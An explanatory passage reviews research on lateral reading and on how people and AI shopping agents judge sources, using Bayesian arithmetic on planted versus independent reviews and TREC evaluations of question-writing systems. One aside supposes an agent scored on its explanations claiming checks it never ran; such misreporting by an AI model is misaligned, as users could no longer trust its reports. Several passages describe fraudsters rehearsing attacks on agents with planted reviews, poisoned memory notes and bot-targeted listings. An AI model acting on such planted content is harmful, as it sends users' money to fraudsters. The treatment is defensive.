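Some students adopt lateral reading but still get little from it because they search badly. Walsh-Moorman and Pytash (2021) followed three American high-school seniors in *Making moves*. Their teacher had shown the class five lateral moves, such as looking up the author and checking quotations. The students recorded their screens and explained their thinking aloud as they evaluated sources, once before a six-week unit and once at the end. Their first source was the American College of Pediatricians' article on bullying, which Wineburg and McGrew had also used.

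One student went from no lateral moves to six, another from one to two and the third from four to eight. But by the end, every one of these moves was a search for the author or organisation behind a source. The students tended to open the first few results without saying why they had chosen them. They never used advanced search terms, and sometimes seemed not to notice that they were reading an abstract instead of a full article. They also accepted the sources they found without checking them.

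Three good students at one school can't show how common these problems are. The before-and-after counts are also hard to compare, because the second task was quite different. The students had already agreed on a group statement that Malcolm Gladwell lost credibility in *David and Goliath* through the way he framed his sources, and they had to defend it by investigating sources he had used. This gave them little reason to question pages that supported their case. One student found a page saying that sociologists had largely abandoned a concept Gladwell relied on, and used it against him without asking how reliable the page was.

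Younger students have more basic difficulties. *Trust issues*, a paper on how adolescents judge online sources, describes a study of 12- and 13-year-olds by Coiro and colleagues. About a fifth understood useful tests of credibility, such as whether other sources agreed, but most had trouble finding the evidence to apply them. Most also didn't know what to do when two websites contradicted each other.

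### When searching makes people believe falsehoods

The five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* are the most serious evidence against telling people to search. Each day, Aslett and colleagues sent participants the most popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the most common rating counted as the right answer.

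In the first and last experiments, some participants searched before judging an article and others didn't. In the other three, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of articles that participants rated true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
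| 2. Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same people before and after, articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The third experiment reused the same articles months later, when fact-checkers would have had time to publish corrections, and the effect was almost as large.

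Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the first and fifth experiments, belief rose more for true articles than for false ones, so people became more trusting overall but not obviously worse at telling the two apart. In the other three experiments, belief rose more for false articles. In the fifth experiment, searching raised belief in true articles by 23 points when they came from low-quality sites and by 9 points when they came from mainstream ones, perhaps partly because people already believed most of the mainstream articles.

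The fact-checkers didn't always agree on which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if any one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect was still in the same direction. But on the simple true-or-false measure, it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked. The articles behind the effect therefore include some on which professionals disagreed, and ordinary readers may understandably find these difficult.

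### Data voids

Aslett's team thinks poor search results explain much of the effect. For some topics and phrases, a search engine has little reliable material to return, and unreliable pages fill the gap. Researchers call these gaps data voids. They are common around new falsehoods because fact-checks take days or weeks to appear, if they appear at all, and low-quality sites copy each other's stories. Publishers can also repeat an unusual phrase so that anyone who searches for it finds only their side.

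In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed into Google and the first ten results they received. The researchers then looked up each news site's score from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. People checking a false article saw at least one unreliable source 38% of the time, compared with 15% for people checking a true one. People who got a substantial share of unreliable results were considerably more likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched. Those who got only highly reliable results believed the false articles about as often as people who hadn't searched.

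People's search terms made a large difference to what they found. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap came from the original article turning up again, but when the researchers excluded it, the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" and that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause widespread hunger that winter. 63% of searches that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable source, while searches for "famine" without that word never did.

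People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for an article's headline or web address, which suggests that better teaching could help. But Aslett and colleagues did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so those who copied a headline may have differed in other ways that made them more inclined to believe the article.

Other studies have had different results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched videos containing misinformation and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already found the videos fairly unconvincing, and there was by then a huge amount of reliable reporting on the pandemic. Both may have contributed to the drop, although Aslett's fourth experiment also used claims about COVID-19 and found the opposite effect.

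### Searching for a claim and investigating its source

People who teach lateral reading can reply that Aslett's participants were not reading laterally. They received brief instructions to search, while the Nebraska students had six lessons on lateral reading. Andrews reports that those lessons covered click restraint and the ways site owners push their pages up the search rankings. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that curricula such as Civic Online Reasoning teach much more than "search online". They chose to test the simple advice because social media companies, charities and government agencies often give it.

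The more important difference is in what people look up. Someone who searches for "engineered famine" is checking the claim in its author's own words. A lateral reader would search for the publisher first, and could avoid the data void. An article in Education Week (2023) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit working to improve health. A reader wouldn't learn from its site that the confectionery maker Mars left because it didn't "want to be involved in advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021, but could quickly find both facts elsewhere. According to the article, students don't do this spontaneously, but they can learn to.

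This is a good answer to the claim that searching always makes things worse, but the trials don't establish that lateral reading would have protected Aslett's participants. The classroom tests relied heavily on organisations whose backers journalists had already identified, while most of Aslett's articles were only a day or two old. Many of the publishers did have a record, though, because Aslett's team took its low-quality sites from an existing list. A student taught to look up the publisher could probably have found that record.

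Knowing that a publisher is unreliable does not settle whether a particular article is false. In Aslett's first experiment, participants made 2,782 judgements of true articles from low-quality sites and 2,275 judgements of false or misleading articles. Someone who dismissed everything from the low-quality sites would have rejected more true articles than false or misleading ones. Caulfield's third move, finding better coverage, addresses this problem. The reader searches for the claim and needs to choose search words that the original publisher didn't supply.

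### What a training recipe for agents would copy

The courses varied in length and subject but followed much the same teaching sequence. Someone who knew the method demonstrated it on a real page, then students practised with help and got feedback. Developers teaching lateral reading to an agent would probably start from this sequence.

In the third Nebraska lesson, which Wineburg and colleagues published in full, the teacher first demonstrates a poor way to judge a website. The teacher opens the Against Malaria Foundation's site and points out its .com address, plain design and bright red donation tabs, all of which might make a student suspicious. The students then look up the charity in groups and learn that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, considers it highly cost-effective. Next, the teacher shows them a tweet from Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers who describes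 his site as the leading one for natural health. When the students look him up, they find that he sells supplements and that American regulators had warned his company three times about illegal claims.

The charity is a good choice because it is trustworthy but looks slightly suspicious. A course that used only bad sites could teach students to distrust everything, and they would still score well until they were tested on an honest site. The same could happen to an agent trained only on fraudulent shops. On the lesson's worksheet, students also list the sources they used and explain how they know those sources are trustworthy, a step that the three students in *Making moves* left out.

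In the nutrition course, students attempted each evaluation before seeing how an expert did it. They watched a short video, answered questions about it and judged a source. Then they watched a screen recording of a researcher checking the same source, which let them compare searches and notice where they had gone wrong. Finally, they tried the method on a new source. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of every query, result and decision in an expert's search, since the verdict alone would not show how the expert reached it.

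The scoring is also a useful model for evaluating agents. On the climate website, Breakstone and colleagues gave two points only to students who questioned the site's backers, gave a sound reason and showed that they had consulted other sites. Students who looked elsewhere but reached the wrong conclusion got one point. Those who rejected the site because they disliked its design got none, although their verdict was correct. An outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, would have treated them as successful. However, if an agent is scored on its written explanations, it could learn to say it has checked other sources when it hasn't, and could exploit this weakness more thoroughly than a student. Developers can avoid this by scoring the log of the agent's searches.

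None of these trials tested demonstration, practice and feedback separately, so it isn't clear which of them a training recipe most needs, though there are a few hints. In the civics course, students who attempted more homework did better, but they may simply have been more diligent. Results also varied between instructors. Before the Nebraska trial, Wineburg and colleagues tried early versions of the lessons with 441 students in a West Coast district. They concluded that they should teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, and revised the course to spend more time on lateral reading.

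It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI agents. At the start, the students' most common mistake was to stay on the page, as 84 of the 87 nutrition students did. A developer may be able to correct that in an agent with one line in the system prompt, so the largest improvement in these trials could be the one that agents need least. That instruction wouldn't help with the problem of the 31 students who looked elsewhere and still misjudged the site. The trials also left open how well students remember what they were taught. A model wouldn't lose its training over a summer, but a habit it learned while answering questions about news sites might not appear when it is buying a jacket.

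The students also had an easier task than a shopping agent does, because the owners of the climate websites had no particular reason to adapt them to a few classes learning lateral reading. A fraudster who wants to deceive a widely used shopping agent can run the same agent on a fake shop repeatedly, changing the shop and the pages about it until the agent buys.

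## When agreement among outside sources is evidence

If the same fraudster wrote a shop's site and the pages about it, an agent that leaves the shop's site only finds more of the fraudster's work. Before trusting several outside sources that agree, the agent has to judge whether they are independent. It can use probability theory to work out fairly exactly how strong their agreement is as evidence, but to do so it needs lateral reading broken down into steps.

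### Five steps for an agent

Schlichtkrull modelled his five-stage verification pipeline on the work of human fact-checkers. The stages are choosing which claims to check, retrieving evidence, assessing the sources, deciding, and reporting to the user. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents about how they work. The answers show where the pipeline closely matches what fact-checkers do.

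Fact-checkers can't check everything. A Nigerian editor described a weekly meeting where his team picks claims that are trending and possible to check. An agent buying a jacket could likewise ignore the founder's note and check whether orders arrive. But a newsroom can skip a claim and publish nothing about it, while the agent still has to buy or decline. If it buys without checking a claim the purchase depends on, it has in effect accepted that claim.

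Schlichtkrull suggests starting the search for evidence with existing fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur. Researchers who build automated fact-checkers treat this as cheating, since no fact-check exists when a claim first appears, but an agent protecting its user has no reason to avoid them. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred primary sources such as court documents and official statistics. When they had no more documents to consult, they contacted an official or an academic, which an agent that can only search and open pages cannot do.

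Fact-checkers assess sources by comparing them with one another, while automated tools usually consider each document separately. A tool that scores pages one at a time can't detect that three of them have the same author. Background descriptions offer some help in judging individual news outlets. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) had a language model describe an outlet from memory and then revise the description using retrieved evidence. *MEDIAREF* (2026) is a public store of such descriptions, which cover topics such as ownership, history and failed fact-checks. A shop that opened last month is unlikely to have such a description.

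People often decide as a group. A Polish fact-checker said everyone on his team must agree before an article appears, because they have different points of view. Several copies of one model would be a poor substitute for such a team, since agents built on similar models make the same mistakes (*Multi-Agent Screening*, 2026). An agent also needs a rule for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory. A fact-checker can call a claim unproven and stop. The agent's equivalent is to abstain, or decline to act, but a user shopping for a jacket may then miss a good one.

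The last stage is reporting. Another Polish fact-checker avoids paid tools so that readers can repeat her checks. An agent could also help readers repeat its checks by listing its searches and the pages it relied on. Schlichtkrull warns that people tend to rely too much on an AI system's decisions, and that explanations reduce this only if they are easy to follow.

He doesn't present the pipeline as a guarantee. The best automated systems in 2024 correctly verified only 60 to 65% of real-world claims. In his own experiment, models did much better when he gave them a fact-check or a warning about the source. An agent on the open web has to find these itself.

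### What three favourable sources are worth

Suppose the agent starts with even odds that the jacket shop is honest. An outside source, such as a buyer's blog, praises an honest shop with probability 0.8 and a fraudulent one with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. One favourable source therefore raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance that the shop is honest.

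Three favourable sources give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the odds become 64 to 1. Multiplying is correct only if the sources are independent, meaning they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. Three strangers who each ordered a jacket might be independent.

Now suppose one person wrote all three blogs. After reading the first, the agent could have predicted the content of the other two whether or not the shop is honest. Those two are echoes, which repeat a claim without adding evidence. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

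Agreement among sources can count against a shop if a fraudster could have planted them. Suppose the owner of a fraudulent shop plants three favourable sources with probability 0.9. This creates a synthetic consensus, in which one party makes several pages look like separate sources that agree. An honest shop doesn't plant sources, so if each source independently favours it with probability 0.8, all three do with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The likelihood ratio is 0.512 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.57. Since this is below 1, finding three favourable sources should lower the agent's estimate of the probability that the shop is honest.

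| Origin of the three favourable sources | Probability if the shop is honest | Probability if it is fraudulent | Odds of honesty | Chance of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent buyers | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| One author | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Earned if honest, usually planted if fraudulent | 0.512 | 0.9 | 0.57 to 1 | 36% |

Agreement becomes much weaker evidence even if only a small share of fraudsters plant reviews. Suppose one in ten plants as many favourable reviews as the agent will look for, and the others get praise at the original rate of 0.2 per source. Three favourable sources then give odds of about 4.8 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If the agent checks ten sources and all are favourable, the odds fall almost to even, because an honest shop would rarely please all ten reviewers and a fraudster who plants reviews always appears to.

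*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that in a small share of line-ups, something steers every witness towards the suspect, guilty or not. If that happens in 1% of line-ups, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if it happens only once in 10,000 line-ups, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this with a Talmudic rule that a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, unanimously found him guilty.

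A biased line-up is equally likely for guilty and innocent suspects, so as the number of unanimous witnesses grows, the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting point of 50%. In the jacket example, only fraudulent shops plant reviews, so unanimous praise can lower the probability that a shop is honest to below its starting point. A mixed set of reviews may therefore be more reassuring than a unanimous one. If nine in ten fraudulent shops plant a full set of favourable reviews and the rest receive praise at the original rate, two favourable reviews and one unfavourable one give odds of 40 to 1 that the shop is honest.

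### Looking for a shared origin

The calculation depends on how the reviews came about, which an agent usually can't see. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that this can't in general be determined from the text of the reports. With the jacket shop's numbers, two favourable sources justify 80% confidence if one copied the other and 94% if they are independent. The text could be identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both, and it will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

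Similar wording is still a useful clue to honest copying, which is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran duplicate-detection software on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 shared a news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 shared other syndicated material, and 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Journalists already allow for such copying by counting sources rather than publications when they apply their two-source rule.

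The software is much less useful against someone who wants to hide the copying. Metales and colleagues had three language models reword 200 articles, and the software linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Bara found a similar weakness in a tool that groups reports by meaning. The tool's average count of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports were written differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of real origins quadrupled.

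Shared mistakes are a better clue to copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that two independent sources will often give the same correct answer but will seldom make the same error. If three reviews give 1987 as the year the jacket shop opened and the company register gives 2026, the reviewers probably copied one another or the shop. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes statistical models that estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources and use it to help determine which answer is true. But using shared mistakes this way requires knowing or estimating which statements are false. If three reviews recommend a fraudulent shop, they share an error, but the agent can't recognise it until it knows the shop is fraudulent.

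Another approach is to ask how each source got its information. A scoring guide in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) groups an agent's citations by "evidence root". Reposts, paraphrases and articles that republish the same press release share one root, while separate interviews or measurements have different roots. Five blogs that summarise the shop's press release therefore count as one root, and two buyers who each placed an order count as two. The agent still has to trust that the buyers placed those orders.

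Many sources are only partly independent of one another. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. He learns nothing from the second copy. He would learn slightly more from two different newspapers that based their stories on the same agency report, but less than from two that had investigated separately.

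According to a formula from survey statistics, *m* reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth *m* ÷ [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.8, and the total never exceeds two, however many reports there are. Bara shows that the formula is exact for one standard model with bell-curve errors, but it need not hold for other models.

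Counting every group of related sources as one can discard real evidence. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models several reports from each of two sources and told them to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the reports had erred independently, this moved the models' probability estimates further from the correct ones. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more careful practice among medical reviewers, who link all the reports of one clinical study and treat the study as the unit, but keep any useful information each report adds.

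Even a complete record of where each report came from wouldn't prove that the reports are independent. Bara points out that seemingly separate documents may depend on an unrecorded common source, and that people who want to appear independent can lie about their origins. Metales and colleagues say they have no solution for outlets that coordinate on a false story without copying one another. A fraudster who writes fake reviews separately, inventing different details for each, would pose the same problem.

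### When another check is worth its cost

An agent could respond to all this uncertainty by checking forever, so it needs a rule for stopping. If the agent would otherwise buy, a check pays when the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of checking plus the value of the honest deals it wrongly refuses. In symbols, the condition is

*f* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w* × *V*

where *f* is the chance that the shop is fraudulent, *d* is the share of fraudulent shops that the check catches, *L* is the loss from a fraud, *c* is the cost of the check, *w* is the share of honest shops that it wrongly rejects, and *V* is what the user gains from an honest deal.

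Suppose a well-known retailer sells a similar jacket for £115. Buying from the unknown shop at £95 saves £20 if the shop is honest and loses £95 if it isn't. The agent estimates a 10% chance of fraud. A further check would cost 10p, catch 70% of fraudulent shops and wrongly reject 5% of honest ones. It would prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.7 × £95 = £6.65. The check is well worth making, since this is much more than the 10p plus the expected 0.9 × 0.05 × £20 = 90p in lost savings.

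Most of the cost here comes from false rejection, which means treating an honest shop as a fake. If the check rejected 40% of honest shops, perhaps because it failed every shop without a long history, the total cost would be £7.30 and the check would no longer save money. Halving the price of searches would hardly change the total.

Sometimes the agent wouldn't buy without checking first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, use a more general principle from decision theory, that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. In their example, an agent remembers a delivery address the user gave it sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send it if it can't.

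Applying this principle to the jacket shows why it matters so much where the reviews came from. The table gives the user's average gain or loss compared with buying the £115 jacket, using the same further check.

| Origin of the three favourable sources | Chance of fraud | Buy without checking | Buy only if the shop passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent buyers | 1.5% | +£18.23 | +£18.17 | Buy |
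| One author | 20% | −£3.00 | +£9.40 | Check |
| Earned if honest, usually planted if fraudulent | 64% | −£53.30 | −£11.38 | Decline |

If three independent buyers wrote the reviews, the check costs slightly more than it saves, so the agent should buy without it. If one person wrote them all, buying unchecked loses money on average, but the check makes the purchase worthwhile. If most fraudsters plant their reviews, even a shop that passes the check is too risky, so the agent should decline without paying for it. Wang and colleagues prove that raising the stakes can move an agent through the same sequence of acting, checking and declining. In the jacket example, the stakes stay constant and only the origin of the reviews changes.

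A check that caught 95% of fraudulent shops would reverse the last result, and checking first would gain the user £3.76 on average, even with planted reviews. But all these figures assume that the check draws on evidence the fraudster doesn't control. If the agent's extra search only turns up a fourth planted page, the real detection rate is close to zero.

A check also can't correct mistakes unrelated to what it checks. Confirming that a shop is honest, for example, won't help if the agent has ordered the wrong size. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) distinguishes between errors an agent inherits from its inputs and errors it makes itself. In the paper's model, checking reduces only the inherited errors.

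### People and agents as verifiers

As Caulfield argues, AI search lets people check sources before they click, which helps them find the right kind of page. But the check may not be independent, since someone who asks an AI system for a shop and then asks the same system whether the shop is reputable may be consulting one source twice. In remarks quoted by Teaching in Higher Ed, Caulfield says AI "doesn't naturally think in terms of provenance", and he urges students to ask follow-up questions about the sources that matter. He has also written a long prompt called Deep Background, partly based on SIFT, to make a language model check claims more systematically. According to AACE, an association for computing in education, he has tested it extensively and found that models using it reach better conclusions and invent less.

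An agent's most obvious advantage is speed. The fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study took almost three and a half minutes on average to find the public relations firm behind minimumwage.com, and an agent could run several of the same searches at once. But it can't find evidence that nobody has published yet. Schlichtkrull gives the example of fake disaster charities. Donations usually peak right after a disaster, when there may be nothing reliable online about a new charity.

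Agents should also be more patient, since they don't get bored and could examine the fortieth result as carefully as the first. But training can teach them to stop early. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found in *EchoSpec* that repeated false claims could fill the top results and halt an agent's search.

People and language models can both judge a source by what they have learned about its reputation. An Indian fact-checker with almost six years' experience told Warren and colleagues that he now recognises misinformation quite quickly. A language model may have learned about far more outlets than he has, but its built-in knowledge includes nothing from after its training, and it may fail to use what it has learned. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models initially favoured some kinds of source over others, but that repeating a claim from a less favoured source could override this preference.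 Telling the models to consider credibility only partly restored it. Agents that keep notes between tasks are also vulnerable because an attacker could plant a good reputation in those notes long before trying to sell anything. Schlichtkrull expects attackers to invest in this much as advertisers invest in people's memories.

Dependence on one search provider is harder to overcome. A person who distrusts the search results can ring the shop's landlord or ask a friend who bought a jacket. An agent with one search tool can rephrase its query, but every result will still come from the same index. Asking other agents may not help. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, retrieval corpus or upstream tool may provide much less than three agents' worth of independent information. A fake page that ranks highly with a popular provider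 could mislead every agent that uses that provider.

The largest difference is that an attacker can test an attack beforehand on a public shopping agent but not on Checker A. A fake shop that fools one copy of the model will probably fool others. Schlichtkrull notes that an attack can target agents built on a particular model family. Some people already write only for machines. When resale prices for a scarce graphics card soared in 2025, they posted fake eBay listings to trick buying bots, with warnings to keep human shoppers away.

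Rehearsal also makes any fixed set of probabilities unreliable. A fraudster who discovers that an agent distrusts three glowing reviews can plant two and add a mild complaint about slow delivery. The mixed set that gave odds of 40 to 1 would then be as suspicious as the unanimous one. An agent is safer relying on evidence that is hard to fake even when the fraudster knows what the agent looks for, such as a payment company's record of several years of completed orders.

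## Tests of whether AI systems check a page against other sources

Hard-to-fake evidence protects an agent only if the agent looks for it and gives it enough weight. Researchers have tested both abilities, starting with software that reads laterally on a person's behalf. Every model tested came out before 2026, so the scores come from weaker systems than the ones people use now.

### Software that reads laterally for a person

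In *ReadProbe*, Zhang and Pradeep (2023) described the first tool they knew of that used a language model to support lateral reading. A reader pasted in a claim or an article, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote five questions that the text raised but didn't answer. The tool searched Bing for each question and passed the top three results to the model, which summarised them in up to 100 words with citations. In the demonstration, a post claimed that vaccines insert microchips and called for resistance to future vaccines against cancer and heart disease. ReadProbe's questions covered the microchips, death rates among young people, how mRNA vaccines work and the future of vaccines.

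ReadProbe always checked other sources because its program automatically ran a search for every question. But it never followed up, so the model had to answer from the three results even if they were poor. Pilot users liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep acknowledged that only a large trial with a control group could show whether it helped people judge what they read.

It was also unclear whether the tool asked the right questions. Zhang later helped to organise two public competitions at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) to test how well AI systems do this. At TREC, research teams try their systems on the same data, and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judge the results. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) describes both competitions in detail.

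In the 2024 Lateral Reading Track competition, four groups submitted ten questions on each of 50 news articles, most important first. Six assessors graded the questions from −1 to 4. A question got 4 if its answer could change a reader's view of the article and could probably be found on a single web page. It got −1 if it was unrelated to the article or made no sense without it. A list's score was the sum of *g* ÷ log₂(*p* + 1), where *g* is a question's grade, with −1 counted as 0, and *p* is its position, so questions near the top counted for more. The organisers divided this sum by the score that ten perfect questions would have earned.

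The best entry, which used GPT-4o (released in May 2024), scored 0.735 out of 1. It came from the only group that prompted the model to question the credibility of the sources mentioned in an article. Across all the entries, about half the questions received one of the top two grades, but more than a fifth were flawed.

The models did best on articles that named many experts, organisations and surveys, because they could write questions about each one. For an article on El Salvador's Bitcoin law, one useful question was whether the economist Steve Hanke was a credible expert on cryptocurrency. They did much worse on a report about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. One of their questions there was which laws protect whistleblowers, which is on topic but has little to do with whether the report is trustworthy. An agent would make the same mistake with the jacket if it researched waxed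 cotton instead of the shop.

Once a system had a good question, it could usually find a useful page. The second task was to search 87 million web pages for answers to questions from the first task. The best entry had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.89, where 1 means the top result was always useful, and even a simple keyword search scored 0.735. Zhang concludes that finding documents is no longer the main difficulty. But before scoring, the organisers dropped 42 of the 300 questions because either every system had done perfectly or there were fewer than three useful pages. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that hardly anyone has answered, such as whether a shop that opened last month delivers its jackets.

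The wording of a search still mattered. Keyword searches for "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?" returned almost nothing useful. The organisers' system got far better results by adding names from the article, such as Gabby Petito. As with Historian K's search for the minimum wage site, the question was sensible but the search terms were too vague.

For each pair of question lists, Zhang also measured the share of all distinct words that appeared in both. The average was 0.210 for two AI systems, 0.165 for two assessors, and 0.169 for an assessor and a system. Zhang takes this as a sign that the models' questions don't match experts' priorities well. But the assessors' lists overlapped about as little with each other as with the models' lists, so these figures don't show that the models asked the wrong questions. The higher overlap between systems suggests that a second model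 would add fewer new questions than a second person would, although this measure misses questions that mean the same thing in different words.

### How the systems compared with experts' research

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how the organisers of the 2025 competition's DRAGUN track (Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News) decided in advance what a careful reader would want to know. Three assessors separately researched each of 30 articles on the open web, and could spend several hours on one article. They looked into the publisher, the author, the main claims and the wider context. Each assessor wrote questions with short answers, each supported by a link. One assessor then merged the three sets into a rubric of at most ten questions.

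A question was worth four points if a reader had to know the answer, two if it was good to know and one if it was nice to know. For an article in The Verge about Epic Games suing Apple, one four-point question was "What is The Verge?" The answers were that Vox Media owns it, that a media-rating site rates it left of centre but highly credible, and that it had failed no fact checks in five years. The assessors wrote the rubrics without using the systems' output, so they could include things that every system had missed.

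Systems again submitted ten questions for each article. For each rubric question, software picked the one or two closest submitted questions, and an assessor gave full credit for a very similar question and half credit for a similar one. The score was the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric has three questions, worth four, two and one points. A system that gets half credit on the first, full credit on the second and none on the third earns four of the seven points, or 0.57.

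The main task was to write a report of up to 250 words, with citations, on what readers should know before trusting the article. Assessors scored each report by how many of the rubric's answers it contained.

| System, 2025 | Task | Score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | Questions | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 with a plain prompt | Questions | 0.307 |
| ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research | Questions | 0.231 |
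| Organisers' system with GPT-4.1 | Questions | 0.226 |
| Organisers' system with GPT-4.1 | Report | 0.230 |
| Organisers' system with gpt-oss-120b | Report | 0.150 |

Perplexity scored highest for questions, but not significantly higher than the next four entries. ChatGPT's research tool could search the live web but did no better than the organisers' system, which used only pages collected before 2022. More searching evidently doesn't help much if a system looks into the wrong things.

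The reports' main weakness was that they left out important information. The best report-writing system covered less than a quarter of the weighted answers, but its score for contradicting them was only 0.013 on the same scale. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) gives article-by-article results for one of the weaker entries. Its reports contradicted nothing in the rubric on 24 of the 30 articles, but on nine articles they contained none of the rubric's answers.

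These scores probably understate how well the systems did. The average rubric had about 18 answers, which is a lot to fit into 250 words, and some answers relied on web pages from 2025 that the report writers couldn't use. The organisers also removed questions that asked two things, even when the software had already picked them as the closest match. No person entered the competition, but a careful human working alone might also have fallen well short of a rubric that combined three people's research, since assessors' questions overlapped so little in 2024.

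The organisers' system sometimes used part of its report to say that it had found no information about a publisher's ownership or reputation. This rarely earned any points, and Zhang suggests that systems should usually leave such statements out. That part of the scoring would suit a shopping agent badly, because someone about to send £95 to an unknown shop would want to know that the agent had looked for evidence of real customers and found none.

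The organisers' system also had trouble deciding when to stop researching. After each round of searches, the model reviewed the evidence and either stopped or explained what was missing, with a limit of five rounds. Its instructions told it to be sceptical about whether the research was complete. With GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025), it stopped after one round on 18 of the 30 articles and used all five on nine. Zhang suggests checking whether the evidence covers particular topics, such as the author and the publisher, instead of asking the model for a general yes or no.

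Zhang and colleagues have released an automated judge, so researchers can run the same test on newer systems without new assessors. The judge ranked the reports in nearly the same order as people did (Kendall's τ = 0.872, where 1 means an identical order), but it agreed with people less closely on the questions (τ = 0.678).

### Judging a news site by its home page

Alwasiak's team also tried to keep poor sources out of its reports by filtering pages with a published set of website trust scores. It set the threshold at 0.7 and gave any site not in the set a score of zero. This is reasonable for news, but it would exclude most of the people who could say whether a jacket arrived, such as a buyer with a small blog. A model could instead rate unfamiliar sites itself.

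In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave three models the home page text of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024, and they could not search for more information. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with ratings by human experts at NewsGuard, which judges outlets on criteria such as transparency and how they correct mistakes.

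The three models correctly classified 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They made more errors on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini classified a third of them as unreliable. All three models misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models' ratings also matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check's experts for over 90% of the sites with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini rated three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

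Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords to explain their verdicts. These included "local news", "neutral tone" and "transparency" for reliable sites, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" for unreliable ones. From the home pages of unreliable sites, the models picked out words such as "Trump" and "deep state". This looks like vertical reading, and a dishonest publisher can easily adopt a neutral tone. The models may also have recognised some sites and remembered their reputations from training, and the experiment can't distinguish this from judging the text. Neither method would help much with a well-written site for a new shop.

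### Giving models the results of a check

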